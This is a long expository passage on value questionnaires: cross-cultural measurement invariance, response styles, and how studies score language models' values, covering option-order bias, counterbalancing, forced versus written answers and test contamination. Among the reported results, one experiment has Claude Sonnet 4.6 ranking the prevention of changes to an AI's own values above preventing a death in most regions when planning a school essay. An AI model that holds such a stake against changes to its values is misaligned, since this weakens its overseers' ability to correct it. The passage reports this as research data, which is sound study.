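Comparing a respondent with a norm group makes sense only if the questionnaire works the same way for both. Psychologists began to doubt that it does when they took value inventories to other countries. The list of values may leave out what matters there, people may use the rating scale differently, and statements may change meaning in translation.

### How inventories fail abroad

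Kopelman and colleagues, who revised the *Study of Values* in 2003, found its content dated and its treatment of religion narrow. A devout Buddhist might get a low religious score from statements written with American churchgoers in mind.

In 1987 the psychologist Michael Bond and an international team asked Chinese scholars which values were fundamental in Chinese culture. They turned the answers, such as filial piety, thrift and a sense of shame, into the 40-item Chinese Value Survey. Students in 22 countries rated the items. Most of the patterns in their ratings resembled those from Western questionnaires, but one, which included thrift and persistence, had no Western counterpart. The social psychologist Geert Hofstede later added it to his dimensions of national culture as "long-term orientation".

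Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) call the value lists of Allport and Vernon and of Rokeach more or less arbitrary. Schwartz's circle is meant to avoid this arbitrariness by covering the whole range of motives, so that any new value falls between existing ones. Humility, a late addition, fell in the expected place, but its three items had an average alpha of only 0.47. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, found that the revised questionnaire measures its 19 values consistently among 9,590 people in China. This shows that Chinese respondents can answer Schwartz's list coherently, but not whether they would have included other values.

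Scale use also varies between countries. In 1995, Chen, Lee and Stevenson reported that Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint of rating scales more often than North American students did, while students in the United States chose the extremes most often. Two countries can therefore have different averages even if their people hold the same values. Centering corrects for a habit of rating everything high or low, but not for a habit of avoiding the ends of the scale, which shrinks the differences between a person's ratings.

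Translators of the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR) have their work translated back into English, and Schwartz comments on both texts until he is satisfied. An item can still work differently across cultures. One item, which Schwartz wrote to measure achievement, describes a woman who wants people to recognize what she achieves. In five of the 49 cultural groups that Schwartz and Cieciuch studied, it also behaved like an item about dominating others. They suggest that recognition may bring influence over admirers. The cause could be the wording of the translations or a real difference between cultures in what recognition brings.

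### Three levels of measurement invariance

Psychologists can test for some of these problems. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it relates to the latent trait in the same way in every group. The usual model describes each answer as

answer = τ + λ × (strength of the value) + error

Here λ is the loading, as in Thurstonian IRT, and τ is the expected answer from someone with a value strength of zero, which the model sets at an average level. Researchers test three increasingly strict conditions.

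| Level | What must be the same in every group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which value | Whether the groups distinguish the same values |
| Metric | Also the loadings λ | How values relate to other things, such as voting |
| Scalar | Also the starting points τ | Average scores |

Comparing group averages requires scalar invariance, the strictest level. Groups with only metric invariance have scales with equal steps but different zeros, like Celsius and kelvin. A rise of ten degrees is the same on both, so a scientist can use either to study how temperature affects ice cream sales. But comparing the raw numbers would make a city at 290 kelvin seem hotter than one at 30 degrees Celsius, when it is about 13 degrees cooler.

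The scalar test mainly detects bias that affects some items more than others. If one group rates all the items for a value half a point too high, and the items have equal loadings, the data look exactly as they would if that group held the value more strongly, so they can pass the test despite the bias.

### The 49-group test

Schwartz and Cieciuch tested the PVQ-RR on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, using 32 language versions. They divided the circle of 19 values into four regions and measured each model's fit on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.90 is acceptable. The index should fall by no more than 0.01 at each stricter level.

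| Region | Configural | Metric | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.877 |
| Openness to change | 0.941 | 0.930 | 0.823 |
| Conservation | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.865 |
| Self-enhancement | 0.941 | 0.923 | 0.803 |

Metric invariance held for the first three regions, though openness to change was at the limit. Self-enhancement, which covers achievement and two kinds of power, failed even at the configural level on another index of fit. After two adjustments to the model, it passed at that level and nearly passed at the metric level. Its model also fitted worse in less developed countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that people facing scarcity distinguish less between kinds of self-interest.

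Scalar invariance failed everywhere, with drops in model fit about seven to twelve times the permitted size. Researchers can still compare how values relate to behavior in these groups, but a difference between two national averages may come from the questionnaire rather than a difference in values.

Schwartz and Cieciuch also think that metric invariance allows comparisons of value hierarchies, the order in which each group ranks its values. This is harder to accept because a hierarchy also depends on averages. If a translation makes the tradition portraits sound more demanding, tradition will rank lower in that country.

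Small shifts can change a country's rank considerably because national averages lie close together. On personal security, the middle half of the groups falls within a range of 0.15 points. If a translation raises answers to one of that value's three portraits by half a point, the country's centered score rises by about 0.16, enough to move it from the 25th percentile past the 75th.

The samples also differed, with an average age of 19 in Costa Rica and almost 46 in South Africa. For both reasons, Schwartz and Cieciuch write that presenting norms would be misleading, and they offer percentiles of the group averages only as a rough guide to what to expect. Hadar-Shoval's team used the medians of these groups as the human benchmark for four chatbots.

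Invariance holds more often when fewer countries are compared. *The cross-national invariance properties of a new scale* (2014) found scalar invariance for ten of the 19 values across nearly all of eight countries. Cieciuch and Davidov compared Germany and Poland on the 40-item version and found that at least some items for nine of the ten values met the scalar condition, which was enough to compare averages. The 21-item version did worse in the European Social Survey. According to *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, earlier studies could distinguish only seven values with it and found metric but not scalar invariance. Researchers who want to compare two countries therefore have to test invariance between those two.

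### What forced choice can correct

Forced choice corrects for differences in how people use rating scales more thoroughly than centering does. A person who avoids the ends of a rating scale still has to rank one statement first and another last, so a tendency to rate everything higher or lower, or to keep ratings close together, doesn't affect the order.

But a conventional forced-choice inventory doesn't measure how strongly people hold their values overall, so it will miss a real difference if people in one country hold all their values more strongly than people in another.

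Forced choice does not fix a list of values that is too narrow, and it can make translation errors harder to find. If a translation makes a statement about tradition sound too attractive, the score for tradition rises and the scores for the values it is compared with fall, so a researcher might look for the problem in the wrong items. Designers who match statements for desirability also have to repeat the matching in each culture, since modesty and ambition may be equally desirable in one country but not in another.

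### The same biases in models

Value inventories written for people leave out much of what distinguishes language models. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) lists accuracy, brevity and intellectual honesty among the values that vary most between Claude's responses. None of these is a separate value on Schwartz's circle, although pleasure and personal safety are included.

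Models also tend to use the middle of the scale. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models' portrayals of different countries with the countries' actual scores on six cultural dimensions. The portrayals clustered near the middle on nearly all six. A model like this will appear to match countries with moderate scores well, regardless of what it has learned about them, so the study took the models' tendency toward a global average into account when assessing each match.

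Translations are harder to check with language models than with people. Psychologists can give both versions of a questionnaire to bilingual people and compare the answers, because the same person answers both. A language model's behavior, however, may differ between languages. If it scores higher on tradition in Arabic than in English, the translation may be at fault, or the model may put more weight on tradition when it writes Arabic. Cultural cues are a further complication, so *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) examined the language of the prompt and explicit cultural framing as separate influences on ten models.

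### When the format matters more than the country

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether a model's match with a culture holds when researchers change how they measure it. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys, each with a four-point answer scale. They reversed the order of the answer options and asked for either an option's number or its full text.

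The standard deviation across the 15 countries in the data was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a third of one step on the answer scale. The changes in format often shifted a model's answers by more than that. Listing "not at all important" first could therefore move a model's answers further than the typical difference between countries.

The researchers also had the models judge cover letters. For each of Hofstede's six dimensions, GPT-4o had rewritten 100 letters in two contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist. The models either compared the two versions directly or rated each one separately. The two methods gave significantly different preferences for three of the six dimensions, and separate ratings stayed closer to neutral. Asking for reasons before the rating had a large effect on long-term orientation and almost none on power distance (the acceptance of hierarchy).

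Preferences also changed when the model played a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Khan and colleagues treat the change of role as trivial, but people in these three roles might reasonably want different things from a letter. A change in preference after the options are reversed is better evidence of instability, because the order gives the model no reason to answer differently.

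Khan's team then examined the finding in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. They asked the model to compare 11 countries in pairs. On a four-point scale with no middle option, it favored some countries. When they added "No preference", it chose that answer every time.

Khan and colleagues conclude that such preferences may come from the format rather than a deep-seated bias. Their result shows that forced answers alone are not enough evidence of such a bias. But "No preference" is the answer a developer would want, and the model may have learned to give it whenever it can. A better test would be a task that involves people from different countries without asking the model to compare them, such as dividing aid among several requests.

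### Claude in twenty languages

Anthropic studied ordinary conversations instead of using questionnaires. It sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task. The sample was spread equally over three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. Researchers had grouped the values from *Values in the Wild* into 339 broader ones, and Claude marked whether each was present in Claude's responses.

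A statistical analysis then reduced the labels to four axes, based on which values tend to appear together: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigor, depth versus brevity, and candor versus execution. The analysis controlled for the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed. The four axes explain only about 15% of the variation left after these controls.

The labels behind these axes aren't ipsative, because marking one value as present doesn't prevent marking another, and a response can receive many labels or few. A position on an axis, however, depends on the balance between its two ends. If all labels count equally, a response with six warmth labels and six rigor labels has the same position as a response with one of each. The position therefore hides the overall level, as a centered profile does, but researchers can recover it by counting the labels. Positions on the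 different axes also don't have to add up to a fixed total, so more warmth doesn't force less depth.

It takes data to tell whether the two ends of an axis oppose each other. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that warmth tended to come with less rigor, and deference with less caution. But depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, as could candor and execution, so a position near the middle of either of those axes may mean that the model expressed both values or neither.

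Anthropic gives positions in standard deviations from the average of all the sampled conversations, so the zero point is relative in another way.

| Axis | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | 0.14 toward deference | 0.09 toward deference | 0.24 toward caution |
| Depth or brevity | 0.14 toward brevity | 0.08 toward brevity | 0.23 toward depth |

Because each model supplied a third of the conversations, the three positions on an axis add up to zero, apart from rounding. If Anthropic replaced Opus 4.7 with an even more cautious model, Sonnet 4.6 would appear more deferential without having changed. These are normative scores with a very small norm group, and they can't show whether Claude is cautious compared with people or with other companies' models.

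The differences are also small. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are furthest apart on caution, but even there, if positions are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 conversation only about 61% of the time.

Claude leaned most toward warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and most toward rigor in English and Russian. It was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. In Anthropic's example, two people ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is.

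This result depends on whether the labels mean the same in every language. Anthropic describes Claude's warmth in Hindi and Arabic partly as polite language. If Hindi speakers expect polite forms in any conversation with a stranger, a "warmth" label may reflect ordinary Hindi more than it reflects Claude. The Decoder reports that Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels and that Anthropic checked them on 800 conversations translated into eight languages. This check resembles a test of scalar invariance, because the labels should stay the same when the content does. It can miss cases where the translation adds or removes politeness, and Anthropic doesn't rule out some remaining bias.

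### What "nearest country" would require

Many studies describe a model by the country whose survey answers are most similar, or place it on a map among nations. Both descriptions assume that the model and the people surveyed use the questionnaire in the same way. This assumption would fail if a model had exactly the same values as country A but its ratings stayed half as far from the middle of a six-point scale.

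| | Tradition | Self-direction |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| Country B | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Model | 2.75 | 4.5 |

The model now looks almost identical to country B. Its loadings are half those of people in country A, so a test of metric invariance would have detected the problem.

Comparing a model with different countries also always produces a nearest country, even when the model's answers are far from that country's. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) compared Claude Sonnet with 90 countries on 55 items from the World Values Survey, chosen because countries differ widely on them. Pourdavood found that Claude's answers to most of the items fell outside the range of all the countries' answers. Describing Claude as having the culture of the nearest country would hide this.

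But a model can fall outside the range of countries and still answer like a person, because individuals vary far more than national averages do. The same problem affects a result from Khan and colleagues, who told models to answer as people from particular countries and found that the models were 6.14 times as far from the countries as the countries were from each other. A prompt built using real survey answers reduced the ratio to 1.94. The countries' positions are presumably averages, and by a rough calculation a randomly chosen person would have a ratio of at least two, so the 1.94 doesn't show that the models answer unlike people. The 6.14 is hard to explain, since even random answers should give a ratio of only about two to four.

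A direct test of invariance would use individual answers from people and from many models. Researchers would check whether the same items group together in both, then compare the loadings, and finally the intercepts. Some results suggest that models could fail the first step. Rozen's team found that, with a plain prompt, the values of the models they tested did not correlate with one another as they do in people. Zierahn's team found that four of the five personality traits nearly merged into one after training. In both cases the items seem to measure something different in models than in people. If so, comparing the averages of the two groups would have no clear meaning.

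Even without such a test, researchers can report how often a model picks the same answer as most people in Denmark or Nigeria, because that comparison doesn't require the model and the people to share a scale. The result describes the model's answers to those questions in that language and format.

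## Wording, option order and the stability of answers

Khan's team found that reversing the order of the answer options can move a model's survey answers further than the typical difference between two countries. People's answers also depend partly on the form of the question, in regular patterns that survey researchers call response styles. Psychologists hoped that forced choice would remove several of these styles at once.

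### The human styles

Acquiescence is the habit of agreeing with a statement regardless of its content. Extreme responding is a preference for the ends of a rating scale. Satisficing, or least-effort answering, is giving an acceptable answer instead of looking for the most accurate one.

In *Satisficing*, Krosnick and Alwin (1987) looked for least-effort answers in the 1980 ratings of 13 child qualities. Almost 10% of respondents gave all 13 qualities the same rating, and another 10.9% did so for all but one or two. People with less schooling distinguished less between the qualities. Parents distinguished between them no more than people without children did, although the topic should have mattered more to parents.

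A forced-choice item rules out most of this behavior because respondents can't agree with both statements or rate them equally. But a respondent who wants to save effort can still mark the first option every time, and Krosnick and Alwin note that some people choose the first or last answer in a list just because of its position. Didenko and colleagues quote the survey researcher McClendon's warning that forced choice "may substitute one type of response effect for another".

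### Which of them models share

In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) took questions from American opinion polls and changed each one in a way known to shift people's answers. They asked nine models each version 50 times and checked whether the models' answers shifted the way people's do.

| Change to the question | Expected human reaction | Models that moved the same way | Models that moved the opposite way | No clear change |
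|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading wording ("Wouldn't you agree...") | More agreement | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| "Forbid" instead of "not allow" | Less support for a ban | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reversed order of options | Preference for options at the top | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Added "don't know" option | Fewer middle answers | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Removed middle option | More mild answers | 6 | 1 | 2 |

The models reproduced human acquiescence fairly well, but none matched people on all five changes. The models also reacted to changes that people ignore. Leading wording raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's agreement by 5.5 percentage points, while scrambling the letters inside words moved its answers to the same questions by up to 28.7 points. Models trained on human preferences reacted less to the wording changes than the versions without that training did, and more to the typing errors.

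These models are old, and current ones probably handle misspelled words better. The mixed results for option order are harder to dismiss, because newer models still differ in which position they favor. In tests by Blumer and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first of two baby names 82% of the time, while GPT-5 Mini did so 51% of the time. With invented cities, GPT-5 Mini chose the first option only 39% of the time.

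### A preference for the letter A

Models also tend to prefer certain answer labels, a bias with no obvious human equivalent. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, on matters such as sex, income and health insurance, and recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer letter. All the models showed a substantial bias involving the letter "A", even when the researchers varied where "A" appeared in the list. Reversing the order of the answers to the question about sex could change whether GPT-2 seemed to represent mostly men or mostly women.

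Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then averaged each model's answers over all possible orders of the options, or a large sample of them. Models trained only to continue text now gave every option almost the same probability, whatever the question. Models trained to follow instructions varied more, but their answers were still closer to equal probabilities than to the census. Even GPT-4, the most human-like model, was closer to the census on only 6 of the 25 questions.

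Guessing is a reasonable reply when a survey asks a language model about its sex or income. The results from opinion surveys are more damaging, because models seemed to agree most with whichever groups had the most evenly divided answers. This apparent agreement reflects how evenly a group's answers are divided more than it reflects the model's opinions.

Part of the letter bias may also come from scoring the probabilities of answer letters instead of reading written answers. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) summarizes research showing that the most probable first letter often differs from the answer the model goes on to write, and that written answers change less when the order of the options changes. Studies that score probabilities, as Pellert's team did, are therefore more prone to letter bias than studies that read written answers.

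### Counterbalancing

If a model picks the first option 60% of the time regardless of its content, and a test always lists privacy before care, the model will choose privacy in 60% of the comparisons. That is a lead of about 70 points on the usual Elo scale, as large as the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro's highest-ranked and lowest-ranked values in LitmusValues.

Counterbalancing means asking each question in both orders. The model then chooses privacy 60% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, which averages to 50% and removes the false preference.

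Averaging works less well when the model also has a real preference. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, studied models that judge other models' answers, and added an order term b to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds of choosing i over j = sᵢ − sⱼ + b if i comes first, or sᵢ − sⱼ − b if i comes second

The table shows how a growing position bias affects the answers of a hypothetical model that would choose privacy over care 80% of the time without this bias.

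| How often it picks the first of two equal options | Privacy first | Privacy second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 86% | 73% | 79% |
| 90% | 97% | 31% | 64% |

A mild position bias barely changes the averaged answers, but a strong one makes a clear preference look weak. Two models with the same priorities could therefore get different scores because position affects one of them more. Cai and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry strengths fitted to averaged answers are generally wrong for this reason, and they instead estimate a single b for each model. The results for names and cities suggest that a value test would need a separate b for each kind of question.

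Rating scales need counterbalancing too. Song's team presented the answer scale in both directions. This cancels a preference for the top or bottom of the list, but not a preference for the middle, because the middle ratings stay in the middle. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) rotates the options so that every rating appears equally often in every position, which takes ten orders for five ratings.

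### What to do when the two orders disagree

Suppose a model answers 100 dilemmas between privacy and care twice, with the options swapped the second time. It chooses privacy both times in 50 of them and care both times in 10. In the other 40 it answers "A" both times, so the value it chooses changes with the order.

| Treatment of the 40 disagreements | Privacy's score |
|---|---|
| Ask only with privacy first | 90% |
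| Average the two orders | 70% |
| Count a tie, worth half a win | 70% |
| Drop them | 83% |

Averaging and recording ties give the same result here, but they can differ when researchers repeat each question. If a model chooses privacy in 95% of trials when that option is listed first and 40% when it is listed second, the average is 67.5%. Researchers who compare the majority answer in each order would instead record a tie, or 50%, and those who drop disagreements would record nothing.

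Dropping questions without a clear answer makes a model look more decided than it is, and two models' scores may then be based on different questions. Trhlik and colleagues dropped about 20% of trials from their main test of country rankings. That was sensible because they wanted to know whether clear decisions change, but it would be a poor way to measure how strong a preference is.

Mazeika and colleagues average a model's answers over both option orders, and they argue that a model that answers "A" in both orders is expressing indifference. GPT-4o did this when the options were $3,000 and a car. It consistently chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Averaging also made their fitted utilities better at predicting choices left out of the fitting.

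Won, Jang and Kim (2026) argue in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* that averaging across the two option orders can hide a failure to engage with the question. They put 18 dilemmas to nine models, 40 times each. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 20 trials of each order, so its average was 50%, the same as a perfectly balanced model's. DeepSeek V4 Flash favored the same letter in both orders on all 18 dilemmas when the researchers used software that left it little room to reason. With reasoning enabled, it did so on only 4, and its choices became fairly decisive.

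Indifference can't easily explain DeepSeek's result, though Won and colleagues don't claim that the answers given with reasoning are the model's true values. Reasoning might produce a preference that the model didn't have before. Making one option much better would help distinguish indifference from ignoring the content, because only an indifferent model should then stop repeating the letter, as GPT-4o did with the car.

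Won and colleagues recommend reporting, beside every score, the share of questions on which the model favors the same letter in both option orders. An indifferent model would do so by chance on about a third of the dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 9 of 18, which is too few to rule out chance.

### Forced and free answers

Instructing a model to choose an answer can change the result. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested ten models in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* They used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements to agree or disagree with and no neutral option. Ten of the 12 earlier studies that had used the test on models had pressed the models to pick an answer.

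Without pressure to choose an option, four of the ten models never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant model gave one for about three quarters of the statements. The researchers read 100 of the invalid replies. In most, the model said it couldn't hold opinions, and in 63 it argued both sides. Threats such as "or I will lose my job" made some models comply more often and others refuse more often.

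They then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write about each statement in their own words, for example in a blog post. On 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version and mostly disagreed in its own text. Neither model showed the reverse pattern on any statement. This one-way change looks more like acquiescence in the multiple-choice answers than random instability, although a habit of disagreeing in essays would produce the same pattern. The essays weren't entirely free either, because the prompt required a clear stance.

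Didenko and colleagues cite studies that disagree about how closed answers affect results. One found that a model's cultural leanings became stronger without them, and another found that answers stayed fairly consistent across formats. Some broad conclusions hold when the test or its wording changes. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that models lean in the same political direction across many questionnaires, and both models in Röttger's study stayed in the same quadrant of the political compass under every wording.

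Researchers still have a practical reason to force an answer. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports that most models otherwise tend to say both options are possible, which gives a judge little to score. But if a model explains both sides when a user asks about a moral dilemma, that reply is the model's behavior. If a model would hedge in 80% of conversations, its forced choices describe at best what it does in the other 20%.

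Refusals are similarly informative. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 10.3% of the dilemmas when Won and colleagues contacted it directly, sometimes on the grounds that a one-letter answer would distort the issue. It refused none through Anthropic's subscription software, so a researcher who used only that software would have missed these refusals. In a separate run, adding general instructions for an AI agent also removed every refusal.

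One compromise is to collect both multiple-choice and written answers. *AuAu* (2026), a test for authoritarian leanings, adds written responses to its closed questionnaire. Three judge models from different parts of the world rate each written response, which counts as authoritarian only if all three agree that it is.

### The task around the question

By 2026, the case for pairwise choices was stronger than Röttger's results would suggest. GPT-4o's ranking of outcomes hardly changed when Mazeika and colleagues varied the spelling, the phrasing of the question and the option labels. Trhlik and colleagues cite an audit of 20.3 million comparisons between places, in which GPT-4o mini gave the same answer in both orders 97% of the time.

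Trhlik and colleagues accept this evidence but point out that all these changes concern the form of the question. They instead varied the task for which the question was asked. Five models compared 15 countries on traits such as culture and democracy, either with no stated task or while planning a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models could reason before choosing. For Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers compared the effect of changing the task with the effects of paraphrasing and changing the temperature.

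| What changed | Share of comparisons with a significant shift |
|---|---|
| Temperature | 5% (8 of 150) |
| Paraphrase | 10% (3 of 30) |
| Task | 37% (22 of 60) |

At a 5% significance threshold, chance alone would make about 7 or 8 of the 150 temperature results and 1 or 2 of the 30 paraphrase results significant. These figures therefore support the claim that pairwise choices are stable when the form changes. The effect of the task is far too large to be due to chance.

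A second experiment used 50 outcomes in the style of *Utility Engineering*. The overall order was similar across tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, because saving a life ranked above receiving money, and money above debt, in every task. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was planning a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when planning a video script, and for none in the other three tasks.

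People also adapt to an audience, so some of this variation may be appropriate. But it complicates value measurement, because Schwartz defines values as goals that apply across situations. In these models, a strong preference, such as for lives over money, meets that definition, but a slight preference between two good causes may exist only in one kind of document. Asking without any task doesn't avoid the problem, since the answers in that condition were among the most unusual of the five.

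### Why repetition isn't a retest

When psychologists retest people, they wait a few weeks so that respondents forget their earlier answers. In the meantime, the respondents' moods, recent experiences and interpretations of the questions also change. A high correlation between the two sets of scores shows that the scores are stable despite these changes.

A model can be retested immediately because a new session retains nothing from the first test. At temperature zero, however, the second run repeats the first calculation, apart from small numerical differences on the server, so the correlation will be close to 1 even if small changes to the prompt would alter the answers. Röttger and colleagues used temperature zero throughout. If they had only repeated their prompts, GPT-3.5 would have looked almost perfectly reliable, but small changes such as asking for its "view" instead of its "thoughts"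 produced contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements.

Repeating a question can make a sample look larger than it is. Ajayi and colleagues asked each question ten times in each of two orders at temperature zero. If the model is fully deterministic, those 20 trials contain only two separate observations.

Higher temperatures show how likely each answer is, but only for one wording. Suppose researchers want to rank models on security. Let M be the variance of the models' true scores, W the variance from wordings that affect models differently, and E the variance from random sampling. With w wordings and n answers to each,

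reliability = M / (M + W/w + E/(wn))

If M is 1 and both W and E are 0.5, the design matters more than the number of answers.

| Design | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 wording, 1 answer | 0.50 |
| 1 wording, 100 answers | 0.66 |
| 10 wordings, 10 answers each | 0.95 |

At temperature zero E disappears, and a single wording gives 0.67 even though every repetition agrees. A fair equivalent of a retest would use new paraphrases, a new order of options and a different task in the second session. For models behind a web interface, the retest should also be run on a later date, in case the model has changed.

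### Items the model has already read

*The Motivation and Methods for Machine Psychology* (Yax and Palminteri, 2026) lists test items that appeared in the training data among the problems researchers have to design around. This problem is smaller with human respondents. A psychology student may recognize a questionnaire, and an applicant may practice for one, but few people have read the items, the scoring key and decades of published results.

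A language model may have read all three. Memorized items raise the score on a knowledge test, but value inventories have no correct answers, so the direction of the error is harder to predict. A model might reproduce the average answers of student samples, or the profile that earlier articles attributed to chatbots. It might also produce Schwartz's circle because it has read that security and tradition go together, and researchers could mistake this for evidence that the model's values have a human structure.

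Paraphrasing only partly protects against a model's familiarity with a published questionnaire, because the model can still recognize a reworded portrait. A better check is to write several new sets of items for the same values and keep them unpublished. If the new sets agree with each other but not with the published inventory, the inventory scores probably reflect training text about the test. Researchers will need to replace the new items once they publish them, because later models may train on them.

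## Whether questionnaire scores predict what models do

A language model that has read about a value inventory could answer it consistently and still behave in ways its scores don't predict. We could conclude that a questionnaire measures values if its scores for different values were related in a coherent pattern and predicted behavior outside the test. Some evidence suggests that Schwartz's questionnaires meet both conditions when people take them.

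### When models reproduce the circle of values

Rozen and colleagues measured how closely the values of six models matched the circular arrangement found in humans. They fitted each model's map of the 19 values to the human map and added up the squared distances that remained, so zero would be a perfect match. The table shows five of the models at temperature 0.

| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt with a name | Prompt with a value anchor |
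|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

The average order of the values was easier to reproduce. Many combinations of model and prompt ranked the values in almost the same order as people do, with correlations above 0.8.

The poor results with the plain prompt are weaker evidence against coherent values than they look. The human circle describes how people differ from each other, but a model with perfectly firm priorities would give the same answers in all 300 runs, so there would be no differences to correlate. Contradictory answers to items about the same value do count against coherence, and Rozen and colleagues report that the plain prompt produced either these or hardly any variation.

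The good results with value anchors have a simple explanation, which Rozen and colleagues found by checking how an anchor affects the other values. A model told to care about one value also gives high scores to that value's neighbors on the circle and low scores to its opposites. For most models, the scores followed a smooth wave. Suppose that an anchor at angle φ gives a value at angle θ the score

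score = average + A cos(θ − φ)

If the anchors are spread evenly around the circle, any two values at θ₁ and θ₂ correlate at exactly cos(θ₁ − θ₂). With 19 values, neighbors correlate at about 0.95 and values a quarter of the circle apart at about 0, as expected for a perfect circle. The researchers supplied the differences between the runs, so the models contributed only their knowledge of which values go together. That knowledge is enough to simulate a human population, which was Rozen and colleagues' goal. They conclude from the results with the plain prompt that models can't be treated as individuals with coherent priorities.

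Correlating scores across different models is closer to what the human studies did. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024) did this in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, giving the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) to 17 models, 15 of which returned usable answers. Nearly all the correlations between values were positive, as if some models rated everything higher than others did. Centering the scores didn't produce the circle either. The sample is small, and six of the 17 models were versions of Qwen 1.5, but the results give no sign that models differ in their values the way people do.

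### The same circle without any answers

Even a perfect circle in a model's answers would be ambiguous, because the wording of the questionnaire already contains much of one. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, analysed the wording without asking a model to answer any questions. They used embedding models, which turn a sentence into a long list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They converted the 57 portraits of the PVQ-RR into such lists and treated each position in the lists as if it were a respondent who had rated every portrait.

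At first there were no negative correlations, because all the portraits share the same grammar and style. The researchers therefore subtracted the average of the 57 lists from each list. If each position in a list is treated as a respondent, this is the same as centering each respondent's answers. It forces the average correlation between the 19 values to be about −0.06, but it doesn't determine which values are opposites.

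The resulting pattern was close to the human one. Across the 171 pairs of values, the correlations calculated from the text had a correlation of 0.74 with those from people's answers in 49 cultural groups. With the best embedding model, the portraits for each value were slightly more consistent than they were in people's answers, with an average alpha of 0.77 against 0.70. Lists of random numbers gave about −0.05.

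A system could therefore produce much of Schwartz's circle by treating similar sentences alike, even if nothing mattered to it. Its training data might also have included online descriptions of Schwartz's theory. Pellert and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for their embedding models but doubt that it matters much. In either case, the structure would come from text and not from the system's priorities.

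The circle found in human values could still be real. Language may have the same structure because people who value security also tend to value tradition, and write accordingly. But we can't tell from a similar circle in a model's answers whether the model has priorities of its own or has only learned how people write about theirs.

An experiment by Song and colleagues suggests that models rely on the wording of questionnaire items. Standard items contain obvious clues to the value or trait they measure. When the researchers reworded the items to make these clues less obvious, the models answered less consistently across items meant to measure the same thing, whereas answers based on firm priorities should have stayed consistent.

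### Ratings, choices and free answers

*STONIC*, from August 2026, is the largest test of whether one kind of answer predicts another. It covers 35 configurations, each a model with fixed settings. Twenty were instruction-tuned and 15 were base models, which only continue text. The researchers gave the models 5,144 situations from four existing collections, including 3,000 from AIRiskDilemmas, and presented each situation in three ways.

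Each model rated every proposed response separately, using six phrases ordered by strength of agreement. It also chose between pairs of responses, each shown in both orders. Finally, it wrote a short answer without seeing any of the proposed responses. Together with the 40-item PVQ, these tasks took 27,944 requests per configuration.

Only 17 configurations gave enough valid ratings and choices for a comparison, partly because base models often fail to follow the required format. In the median configuration, about 73% of choices went to the response the model had rated higher, with tied ratings counted as half. The result met all of the study's criteria in 10 of the 17, all instruction-tuned. The criteria included enough valid answers in every collection and a result that didn't depend on any single collection. Ratings and choices still agreed more often than chance in all 17 configurations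 and all four collections.

Agreement was weaker when the models wrote their own answers. The researchers used a program to identify the values expressed in each text, ranked the ten Schwartz values for each configuration and compared the rankings.

| Rankings compared | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 |
| Choices and free answers | 0.50 |
| Ratings and free answers | 0.43 |
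| PVQ and free answers | 0.04 |

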